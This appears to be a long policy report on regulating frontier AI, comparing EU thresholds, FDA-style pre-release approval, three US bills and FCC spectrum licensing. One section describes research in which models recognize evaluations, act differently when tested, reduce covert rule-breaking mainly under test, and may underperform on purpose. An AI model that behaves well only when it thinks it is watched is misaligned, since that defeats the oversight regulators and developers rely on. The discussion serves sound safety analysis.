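Tools are software that a model can operate, such as a browser or a program that runs code. With tools, a model that could previously only describe how to attack a network may be able to attempt the attack. The Commission recognizes that tools matter and advises developers who dispute a systemic-risk label to describe the tools they expect their model to use. It is less clear how the rules apply when another firm adds the tools. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes this kind of uncertainty to laws that do not clearly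 define what a model is or where the surrounding system begins. If the tools are part of the system, a different EU rule may apply, under which a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. But that rule covers only high-risk systems, and the accuracy requirements for those systems will not apply before December 2027.

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a service gives its model before a user types anything. A company can rewrite it in a minute, and some edits matter far more than others. Deleting "do not give a diagnosis", for example, could lead a wellness app to diagnose users as a doctor would. It would be more sensible to have companies keep a dated log of prompts for officials to inspect after an incident, and to require new tests only when an edit removes a safety instruction, than to require a new registry entry for every edit.

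Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the answers of another. Suppose a rival uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations to distill Heron, including those needed to generate Heron's answers. Under the guidelines, the rival counts those operations but not the 8 × 10²⁵ that went into Heron. The copy would still be a general-purpose model with ordinary duties, but the EU would not presume that it carries systemic risk, even if it had most of Heron's dangerous abilities. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model if it found out about those abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that no existing regime can independently check reported compute, or whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

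The 510(k) route offers a partial remedy, because each filing must name the device's predicate, which let researchers trace the ancestry of the failed hip. An AI registry could likewise require each entry to name the models that the new one was distilled or fine-tuned from. If someone found a dangerous fault in Heron, officials could then look up its descendants. But officials should not copy the FDA's practice of letting a descendant rely on its ancestor's safety finding.

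Giving a model more computation at the time of use is the hardest case, because the model itself doesn't change. A service can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose Heron finds a way into a certain computer system in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, so a model that looks unreliable in a single test may be dangerous in the hands of someone who can make 50 attempts.

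*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that they all depend on training, not on computation at the time of use. Requiring a new registry entry whenever customers bought more computing would be unworkable, since they do so every day. A registry could instead record the most computation per task that the developer used when testing the model for dangerous abilities, and require new tests before the developer offered customers much more.

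## Proof of safety before release: the case for and against drug-style approval

A device maker can often reach the US market by showing that its product resembles an older one, but the maker of a new drug has to test it on people and cannot sell it until the FDA has reviewed the results. Many people want to treat frontier AI like a new drug. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators he would create an agency to license the most capable systems. By December 2026 Congress had three bills that would each adopt some version of the idea.

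### How a drug reaches the market

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. Both the testing and the veto are essential. President Biden's executive order made developers report some test results, but no approval depended on them, so it was not approval regulation.

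The FDA makes its first decision long before a drug is sold, when a company that has tested a molecule on animals needs permission to give it to people. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in 20 to 100 healthy volunteers. Phase II trials involve up to several hundred patients, and Phase III trials roughly 300 to 3,000. These later phases test whether the drug works as well as whether it is safe. The FDA sees the results on about the same schedule as the company, though in less detail.

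The company then submits a large dossier with the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label stating what the drug treats, the dose and the known risks. After approval, the company has to report harmful reactions, and the FDA often orders further studies, called Phase IV trials. The FDA can also inspect factories, demand new warnings or take the drug off the market.

A company earns nothing from a drug until the regulator approves it, so it will pay for trials it would otherwise skip. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a product that turns out safe and lose $2 billion from one that turns out dangerous. If p is the probability that the product is safe, launching is profitable on average when p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2, or when p is above two-thirds. But if a dangerous product would do $20 billion of harm, mostly to other people, a regulator that counted all of the harm would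 want p to be above 20/21, or about 95%. Because the regulator can block the release, the company has a reason to keep testing until the evidence meets the regulator's standard, or to drop the product.

Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies make most of their profit from their newest products, partly because of patents. Even a rich company therefore needs the FDA's goodwill for the drugs it has not finished testing. This incentive would probably work on frontier developers too, since they also depend on a stream of new products.

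### The argument for an "FDA for AI"

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made the comparison in a 2017 article, *An FDA for Algorithms*. He argued that complex drugs resemble "black-box algorithms", and that dangerous algorithms could cause crises like those the FDA has faced. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasizes what the FDA's rules have taught the public about drugs. Together, they suggest this argument:

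1. Nobody can reliably predict the effects of an advanced AI model from its design, just as nobody can reliably predict a drug's effects from its chemical structure.
2. Some of the possible harms are too serious for the government to wait until they happen.
3. Companies will not produce enough evidence about safety and benefits unless someone makes them.
4. Tests before release can show how a model will behave afterwards.
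5. The power to block a release is the most effective way to make companies run those tests and take the results seriously.

The conclusion is that the government should approve the most capable models before their developers release them.

AI Now, however, takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and it thinks FDA-style review would work best for finished applications. It warns of "potentially intractable challenges" in reviewing the general-purpose models underneath, such as identifying every possible harm in advance. It suggests that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide for those models. The report therefore supports the third and fifth premises much better than it supports the conclusion.

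The history of medicine supports the third premise. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. In support of the fifth premise, AI Now observes that the FDA has much less power once a drug is on sale, and that large technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense. A company cannot budget for being refused approval in the same way.

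### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fails to meet several of the conditions that make drug approval workable. One problem is defining the product. The FDA approves a molecule that stays the same from year to year, but developers change frontier models often. An approval could cover one fixed version of a model, with the tools and safeguards that the developer tested, but the regulator would then have to decide which changes need a new approval, as the FDA does for medical devices.

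Uncertainty about harm is more serious. Carpenter and Ezell use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, for situations where people cannot assign reliable probabilities to outcomes. Drug reviewers usually know which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed standard measurements of liver damage and statistics for judging the risk.

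If a harm occurs in a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failures is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The calculation works only if doctors are looking for liver failure and the trial patients resemble those who will later take the drug.

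Neither condition holds well for a frontier model. No one has a complete list of what to look for, and attackers search for the requests that testers missed. The numbers are also much larger, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million risky requests.

Drug approval also mostly weighs risks and benefits to the same person. A cancer patient may reasonably accept a drug with a small chance of killing them. When someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's network, the patients who suffer did not benefit from it and never agreed to the risk. AI Now makes a similar distinction between people who use AI systems and people on whom the systems are used. Medicine has some experience with harms that spread, such as infections from products made from living cells, but Carpenter and Ezell note that specialists often know the warning signs.

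Dispersed development is also a problem, but drug law offers a solution to part of it. One company, the "sponsor", prepares the dossier and answers to the regulator, even if somebody else discovered the molecule. AI law could likewise make whoever wants to release a model its sponsor. Heron's developer would file for Heron, and the firm that fine-tuned it would file for the tuned version, using the developer's test data where it had none of its own. This would not work for a model with public weights, since thousands of people could alter it without asking anyone.

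Drug regulators also get help from outsiders. Hospitals and funding agencies know about trials, doctors decide what to prescribe, and insurers can refuse to pay. An AI developer can build a model and use it internally without involving any such outsiders. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

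Frontier AI does meet one of the conditions well. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, though they acknowledge this is unproven. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, far fewer than there are drug companies.

These problems don't refute most of the argument. Companies may still produce too little evidence, and a veto may still be the best way to get more. The fourth premise, that tests predict behavior after release, is much weaker.

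### What could transfer from drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell want regulators to experiment, learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests before settling on a system. They also argue that approval can work alongside the alternatives that libertarian critics prefer, such as lawsuits and industry self-regulation. Medicine uses both approval and liability, with some friction between them.

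AI Now would begin by having developers document their base models and training data, because a company that builds a medical or legal product cannot evaluate it properly without that information. It also sees lessons for AI in the FDA's database of harmful incidents. Neither measure depends on being able to prove that a model is safe.

AI Now's proposal to require evidence of benefits is more demanding. The FDA can approve a drug with dangerous side effects because it knows what the patient gains. Most proposals for AI approval cover only safety, so the regulator would have no way to decide how much risk is worth accepting. But measuring benefits brings back the problem of intended use. A headache drug has to relieve headaches, while a general-purpose model could be excellent at programming and useless for legal advice.

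Permission to test may be the part of drug approval that would matter most for frontier AI. A drug company needs it before giving a new drug to the first volunteer, years before any sale. A system that reviewed only public releases would miss Heron's three months of internal use. The closest equivalent for AI would be requiring permission before employees give a new model real work, access to the company's computers or a part in building its successor. Limited tests on isolated computers could come before that permission, as animal tests do for drugs.

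### Delay, capture and free speech

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two advocates of light regulation, criticized the proposal in a 2023 essay, *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. They called it "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" and objected to the delays, the risk that companies would capture the regulator, and the threat to free speech.

Delays in FDA review harm patients who would have benefited from a drug, but those patients rarely know it, whereas deaths from an approved drug are widely reported. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. Delay could do more harm in AI because models become outdated so quickly. A six-month review takes up a small part of a drug's commercial life but perhaps most of a model's time at the frontier. A slow regulator could also make people less safe if developers had to wait for permission to fix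 a dangerous fault.

Supporters can reply that approval need not take as long for AI as for drugs. Drug trials are slow mainly because doctors have to recruit patients and wait to see how the drug affects them, while testers can put thousands of questions to a model in a day. Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to approve some drugs for serious diseases sooner, on early evidence such as a shrinking tumor, if the company completes further trials afterwards. An AI regulator could similarly approve a limited release while testing continued, and let developers make urgent safety fixes immediately. With those two changes, delay would remain a strong objection to requiring approval for every AI product, but it would be a weaker objection if the rule covered only a few frontier models.

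AI Now concedes much of the critics' case on regulatory capture. Fees from drug companies help pay for the FDA's reviews, and the agency has to account to those companies for its budget. Staff move between the agency and the industry, and the cost of approval protects large companies from smaller competitors. Suspicion is reasonable when AI companies ask for licensing, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2023.

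Congress could reduce the problem by funding the regulator from taxes and exempting companies that do not build frontier models. Letting companies write their own safety rules would not avoid industry influence either, which is why the advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate wanted the government to set the standards. But capture would be harder to notice in AI than in medicine, because outsiders have fewer independent measurements to check the regulator's decisions against.

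The free speech objection is that AI models produce text and images, so requiring permission to release one resembles government censorship before publication, which US courts view with great suspicion. AI Now listed the First Amendment among its unanswered questions and suggested that a rule about selling a product might be easier to defend in court than one about marketing it.

A regulator that tested only for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, would be easier to defend than one that judged a model's opinions. But the same legal power can be used for either purpose. Chinese officials use their pre-release access to models mainly to look for forbidden content, and an American administration could be tempted to add political questions to a safety test. Congress could make this harder by listing in the statute the dangers that justify refusing approval and by letting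 developers appeal to a court.

### When a model can recognize the test

All of these replies assume that the tests are informative. A drug has the same chemistry in a clinical trial as it does in a patient's home. Doctors often don't tell patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because patients' expectations can affect the results, but the drug itself can't change its behavior in response to being tested.

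AI models increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Developers have since released far more capable models.

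Models sometimes behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore have been specific to tests.

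Car regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen deliberately programmed millions of diesel cars to recognize a laboratory emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval process. An AI model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, so inspectors who look only for deliberate fraud would miss the problem.

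If a model can recognize when it is being tested, the test results could distort an approval decision. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of a certain kind of situation, but recognizes 80% of the tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see a failure in only 1% of their tests (0.2 × 5%).

A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a drug. With a drug, 3,000 trials without a failure suggest a true failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. If a model recognized 80% of 3,000 trials as tests, only the other 600 would be informative, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 200. If it recognized all of them, the clean record would set no limit on its failure rate outside testing. Testers cannot simply correct for this, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

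A model's ability to recognize tests undermines some results more than others. If a model writes a program that breaks into a well-defended computer, it has that ability, whether or not it recognized the test. A poor result is harder to interpret, because the model may have done badly on purpose. Testers can get stronger evidence by training the model further on the task to see whether its performance suddenly jumps. Tests of what a model chooses to do, such as whether it deceives its users, are more vulnerable because a model can easily behave well during a test.

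Experiments can justify a refusal more easily than an approval. This is awkward for a drug-style system, in which the developer has to prove its product is safe.

Regulators could make tests harder to recognize by building them from records of real work, with private details removed. They could also copy the phases of drug trials more closely. A developer might first release a model to a few hundred vetted customers, monitor its use closely, and expand only if nothing alarming happened. That would produce evidence from actual use, but it would also expose real people to the failures it was meant to find. A few months with a few hundred customers also might not include the rare situation in which the model does something catastrophic. Reporting and withdrawal after release would matter even more than they do for drugs, and withdrawal works only while the developer controls the weights.

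### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would put parts of this system into US law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
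|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| What the developer must show | Enough to win approval before release | That the model meets government safety standards | No binding federal safety standard |
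| How the government can stop a release | By withholding approval | By an order from the Commerce Secretary | By using its power to block dangerous models |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service). It is the closest of the three to drug approval, because a developer could not release an advanced model without permission. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) already describes that practice as licensing.

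Drug companies run their own trials and the FDA checks the results, but under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test the models themselves, both before a company used a model internally and before it released one. If the act covered Heron, officials would have tested it before the three months of internal use, while MONITOR would require approval only before the public release.

The draft also covers AI that helps build more capable AI. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Drug approval has no equivalent, since a new drug does not help invent the next one. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models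 take against third parties, which partly addresses the problem that the people at risk are often not the users.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarizes the original version from July, which relied largely on disclosure. Developers would publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, covering its abilities, intended uses and risks. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post critical of that version, points out that a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to define "substantial modification", license the verification organizations and write their conflict-of-interest rules, though the bill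 created the office in a single line of its definitions.

Independent organizations could employ specialists whom the government would struggle to hire, and several of them could check one another's methods. But these organizations might also compete for work by being lenient, particularly if developers choose and pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its assessment of a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed, suggested that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from nothing. That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach while the number of developers stays small.

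The institute also warned that a requirement to pass government assessment is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Under MONITOR, a staff shortage would delay releases, since no model can be released without approval. Under a system that allows release unless an official objects, the same shortage would let dangerous models through. Congress would probably hear about a backlog of approvals because developers would complain, but a model that officials had no time to examine might go unnoticed.

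The choice is harder when models can recognize that they are being tested. The public might take an approval from MONITOR's regulator to mean that a model is safe, when the tests had shown only that it behaved well in tests. An order blocking a model could rest on more reliable evidence, because testers would have seen the dangerous ability. The most defensible arrangement is probably to require permission before both internal use and release, refuse it when tests reveal a serious danger, and avoid calling a model safe just because it passed.

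The bills may also come too late. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but no government evaluators would be working inside the companies to find one until the other measures took effect.

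## Scarcity and interference: what spectrum licensing offers AI

Drug regulation is mainly concerned with whether a product is safe, but radio regulation began because even safe transmitters can make each other useless. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, deals with this by licensing the use of the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals. Tom Wheeler, its chairman from 2013 to 2017, writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that it oversees more than three million licenses. He was responding to Sam Altman's call for an agency to license the most capable AI systems, and he thought the FCC's experience counted against the idea.

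### What a radio license records

A typical license names the holder, the frequency, the place, the maximum power and the expiry date. A commercial FM station's license, for example, gives the antenna's location and height and lasts up to eight years.

These few facts are enough to predict interference. Suppose a radio can receive a station clearly only if its signal is at least 100 times as strong as any other on the same frequency. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener 10 kilometers from one station will hear it clearly only if any equally powerful station on that frequency is at least 100 kilometers from the listener, since (100/10)² = 100. Hills and buildings complicate the calculation, but engineers can still work out from the paperwork whether a new station would drown out an old one.

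The first American radio licensing law, passed in 1912, did little more in practice than require stations to register. Courts held that the Secretary of Commerce could not refuse a license and, in 1926, that he could not make a station keep to its assigned frequency. Almost 200 new stations started broadcasting within about seven months of the 1926 ruling. Many chose whatever frequency and power they liked, and listeners in some cities heard mostly noise. A list of stations could not stop two of them from using the same frequency. Congress responded in 1927 by creating a commission that could refuse licenses, and the FCC took over its work in 1934.

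### Who gets the frequency

When two applicants want the same frequency in the same town, only one can have it. For decades the FCC chose between them by holding hearings, which could take years, to compare such things as the applicants' experience, local ties and programming plans. In the 1980s the agency tried lotteries for mobile phone licenses, which attracted hundreds of thousands of applications, many from speculators who hoped to sell a winning license to a phone company. Since 1994 it has auctioned most commercial licenses, raising more than $200 billion. Auctions are much faster than hearings, but a high bid isn't evidence that the winner will behave well.

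The law also requires the FCC to decide whether a license would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The Supreme Court upheld this standard in 1943. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase complained that the phrase had no definite meaning. He also rejected the usual reason for having officials choose who gets a license, that frequencies are scarce. He argued that nearly everything valuable is scarce and that people normally decide who gets it by buying and selling.

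Other critics worry about free speech, because a station that needs its license renewed has reason to please the FCC. At a Senate hearing in December 2025, Democrats attacked the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, over comments that pressured ABC's affiliates to take the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel off the air, as FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025) reports. Officials who licensed AI models "in the public interest" would have similar influence over the models' output.

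Wheeler makes almost the opposite complaint. The FCC originally expected broadcasters to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licenses, but the industry gradually persuaded it to weaken or drop those expectations. Both complaints can be right, because a vague standard lets officials demand too much at one time and too little at another.

### Space debris and banned manufacturers

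Long before anyone proposed licensing AI, the FCC was using its radio powers to limit orbital debris, such as dead satellites and fragments that could destroy working ones. Satellite operators need its permission because satellites transmit radio signals. In 2004 it began requiring all applicants to explain how they would limit debris. In 2022 it gave operators five years after the end of a mission to remove a satellite from low orbit, replacing a 25-year guideline.

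The FCC issued its first space debris fine in 2023. The satellite TV company DISH had committed to moving an old satellite about 300 kilometers above its working orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and got only about 122 kilometers above it. DISH agreed to pay $150,000. The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) still lists the debris docket as long-term work.

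The other extension involved equipment authorization, which covers products rather than the people who operate them. Almost every electronic device gives off some radio energy, so manufacturers must show that each type of device stays within set limits before they sell it. In November 2022, the FCC adopted rules against authorizing certain equipment from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei and ZTE, which American officials considered a security risk (FCC, 2026). Under these rules, a new Huawei router could be refused authorization even if it passed every emissions test.

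Both extensions worked partly because the companies already needed something from the FCC. The agency could add a condition to an existing application and did not have to search for the companies it wanted to regulate. It could also borrow expertise from NASA, which had already developed guidelines on debris, and from security agencies, which decided which equipment was dangerous. Compliance was fairly easy to check, because radar can track a satellite and officials can usually find out who made a router.

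The FCC had stronger legal support for the equipment ban than for its orbital debris rules. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring the FCC to adopt the ban. The Communications Act, the main source of the FCC's powers, does not mention orbital debris, so the agency relied largely on the public interest standard, which a court might read more narrowly after *Loper Bright*.

Most of these advantages are missing for AI. A developer normally needs no permission from the FCC to release a model, so the agency has no application to which it could attach a condition.

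### How far AI resembles radio

Spectrum-style licensing would let the government decide who may operate frontier AI and on what terms. The argument for it is roughly that frontier AI depends on scarce resources, uncontrolled use harms other people, and officials can find anyone who operates without permission.

Advanced chips and electricity are scarce, and a company that fills a data center with a training run keeps everyone else from using it during the run. But companies already buy chips and power at market prices, so no official has to choose between applicants, and Coase's objection applies. The scarcity largely disappears after training, because anyone with a model's weights can copy them as often as they like without taking them from anyone else. Running the copies still takes chips, but usually far fewer than training did. A government that limited the number of AI licenses would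 therefore create a scarcity that does not come from the technology.

Finding unlicensed operators is much harder for AI than for radio. Illegal broadcasters can be located from their own signals. Two vans parked a few kilometers apart can each measure the direction of a signal, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. Wheeler describes the FCC shutting down a pirate station made up of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter hidden in a Brooklyn attic.

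Wheeler also expects "pirate AI", because people can download free models and modify them, but officials can't trace it with a direction finder as they can a pirate radio station. They can spot a large data center by its size and electricity use, but can't learn much from these about what the models inside can do. A modified model on a private computer is harder to find. The open models he had in mind in 2024 were small and fairly weak, and developers have since published the weights of far more capable ones.

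Interference also gives license holders a reason to police each other. A station whose broadcasts break up will complain to the FCC, and its listeners may too. If someone used Heron to attack a hospital, by contrast, rival AI developers would lose nothing and might never hear about it. A bad enough disaster could bring stricter rules for the whole industry, so developers have some interest in how their rivals behave, but that is a weak substitute for the daily complaints that interference produces.

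The most important difference is what officials can predict from an entry. Radio records are so useful because an engineer can calculate from a station's frequency, location and power who would suffer interference before anyone builds it. A model registry that copied the radio license could easily record each model's size, training compute and data, but nobody can calculate from these whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon.

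A license's expiry date would be easier to borrow. In the United States, a drug approval or device clearance generally lasts until someone withdraws it, so the regulator has to notice a problem and act. A fixed-term license requires the holder to apply for renewal. If permission to run a frontier model lasted only a year, officials would review the model even if its developer had reported no changes. However, the review can become a formality, since the FCC renews nearly all broadcast licenses.

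### Testing the product instead of licensing the user

Equipment authorization may be a better starting point for most AI than the radio license. Someone who buys a Wi-Fi router can use it without applying to the FCC, because the manufacturer has already shown that this type of router stays within the limits. Few people would want a system in which every user of a chatbot needed a license. This is how the two systems differ, and how each might apply to AI:

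| | Radio license | Equipment authorization |
|---|---|---|
| What gets an entry | Permission to transmit on certain frequencies | A type of product |
| Trigger | Transmitting, even to test a new device | Selling or importing the product |
| Who needs permission | The operator | The maker or importer, but not the user |
| What officials want to know | Whether the signal would disturb others | Whether a sample stays within emission limits |
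| Possible AI version | Permission to run a powerful model | A tested version that anyone may use |
| Heron's three months of internal use | Covered | Mostly missed |

The choice of trigger determines when a rule would first apply to a frontier model. Testing a new transmitter over the air normally requires an experimental license, even if the inventor never sells the device. A rule modeled on that license would apply to Heron as soon as its developer began using it internally. A rule modeled on equipment authorization would apply only when the developer offered Heron to customers.

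Under the equipment rules, someone who independently alters an authorized device becomes responsible for making sure it still complies, while the original authorization holder stays responsible for changes made under its authority. The firm that fine-tuned Heron used the developer's tuning service, so under these rules the developer would probably remain responsible. Someone who downloaded published weights and removed the safeguards would be acting independently, so they would become responsible.

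Equipment authorization would be harder to apply to AI models than to radio equipment because models are harder to test. A laboratory can measure a router's emissions and compare them with a numerical limit, and the result does not depend much on who later owns the router. A model's effects depend heavily on what its users ask for, and there is no agreed limit to measure them against. Equipment authorization would therefore work better for narrow requirements with a clear pass mark, such as whether a model's audio output carries a detectable watermark, than for a general finding that the model is safe.

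### Wheeler's case for duties without licenses

Wheeler points out that a license excludes everyone who does not hold one and imposes duties on those who do. His example is an English law of 1552 that licensed pubs to control "abuses and disorders". In his view the duties matter far more to the public than the exclusion, and a government can impose them on everyone.

In Wheeler's experience, excluding others mostly helped the license holders. Spectrum licenses created near-monopolies, and the holders turned their economic power into political power. Wheeler expects the same if a few large AI companies receive what he calls a "golden ticket". He would instead create a federal agency to oversee standards for everyone who offers AI, with industry, government and civil society developing the standards together. He called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because Altman had asked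 for standards and an agency as well as licenses.

The standards would cover a product's effects and leave its design to the company. Wheeler's favorite example is the toy Tickle Me Elmo. It gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the FCC's limits, but the FCC did not tell the manufacturer how to build it.

Wheeler's argument is persuasive for most AI products, but parts of it apply less well to frontier models. Spectrum licenses have to exclude people because two stations cannot share a frequency in the same town. An AI license, like a driver's license, need not limit the number of holders, so it would not have to create monopolies. The cost of qualifying would still favor large companies, though less than a fixed number of licenses would.

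Pirate AI is also a problem for Wheeler's proposal. Someone who secretly runs a modified model can ignore a standard as easily as they can operate without a license. Both duties and licenses would still constrain companies that serve the public openly.

The most serious difficulty is that some of AI's effects may become visible only after they have happened, whereas Elmo's manufacturer could measure the toy's signal before selling it. Wheeler gave priority to harms such as fraud and discrimination, for which courts can punish offenders and compensate victims afterwards. But if a model helped to start an epidemic, enforcement would come too late. The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest for irreversible harms, which are also the main reason for treating frontier models separately.

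### The FCC turns to AI

The FCC's recent moves have been more about preempting state AI regulation (overriding it with federal law) than about setting standards for AI. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to consider whether state AI rules interfered with its work. On September 30 the commissioners voted unanimously to ask the public about this in two proceedings (Bonner and Tate, 2025, *HWG LLP AI & Emerging Technologies Alert*).

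One was a proposal on local permits for wireless networks. In it, the FCC noted that mobile operators use AI to manage their networks and asked whether state AI rules effectively prevent them from providing service (Federal Register, 2025). The other, an inquiry into obstacles to wired networks, included a similar question. Both relied largely on Section 253 of the Communications Act, under which states may not "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a telecommunications service. According to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), Carr had already suggested using this section, saying that states might be regulating some AI services too heavily.

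The narrowest version of the idea is reasonable. If a state banned phone companies from using AI to route calls around a damaged cable, the ban could well obstruct a telecommunications service. INCOMPAS, a trade association, asked the FCC to look at state limits on AI in network management, fraud prevention and permit processing, and said this would not amount to regulating AI models in general.

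Few state AI laws are of that kind. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed preemption in a letter of December 18, 2025. They wrote that the FCC could not plausibly claim such power over software unless it was ready to "regulate the entire economy, from self-driving cars to the practice of law" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *State Attorneys General to FCC*, 2026).

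They also argued that the FCC's question was too vague to support any later action, that the agency had no authority over information services such as AI, and that preemption would harm states' efforts to protect their residents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption Rule* lists the kinds of law at stake, including rules on deepfakes, using AI to set rents, and telling people when they are talking to a machine. In January 2026, 19 states filed a similar objection in the wireless proceeding (California and other states, *Reply Comments*, 2026).

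The attorneys general have the better argument on these laws. Section 253 also has an exception for state requirements that protect public safety and consumers' rights without favoring one competitor over another. Under that section, the FCC can override a state requirement only as far as necessary to remove the violation, so it would be hard to override a whole state AI law because one clause affected phone networks. The FCC had asked commenters for legal theories to support its authority, which suggests that it did not have a strong one of its own.

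### A disclosure standard that has not appeared

President Trump gave the FCC a more ambitious task in an executive order on December 11, 2025, which told its chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Under such a standard, developers would file information about their models with an agency whose experience is with radio stations and phone companies. The FCC knows how to run a very large registry, though its license database has gaps.

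The legal basis looks even weaker than for the September questions. Section 253 concerns state barriers to telecommunications and does not mention collecting information from AI developers, so the FCC would need another source of power to require reports. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that there isn't one. The Communications Act defines an information service as something offered "via telecommunications", and federal policy no longer classes broadband as telecommunications, so the advocacy group concludes that AI reached over the internet falls outside even the FCC's implied powers. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, called its authority "very dubious" at the December hearing and said it had no means of overriding state law without a federal framework.

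The day after the order, Carr announced that the FCC would begin the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). He told senators the following week that he was open-minded about the result. Accounts differ on the deadline. FedScoop reported that the FCC had 90 days from the order, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that the 90 days would start only when the Commerce Department published its evaluation of burdensome state AI laws. Commerce was supposed to publish it by March 11, 2026, but had not by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

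The FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding by early December 2026. Its inquiry into wired networks led to a formal proposal in June. The FCC's *Build America* (2026) would generally give local governments 120 days to decide on requests to install cables and would limit the fees they charge. No section of the proposal is about AI. The law firm's later summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026), lists several last-minute changes and does not mention AI either.

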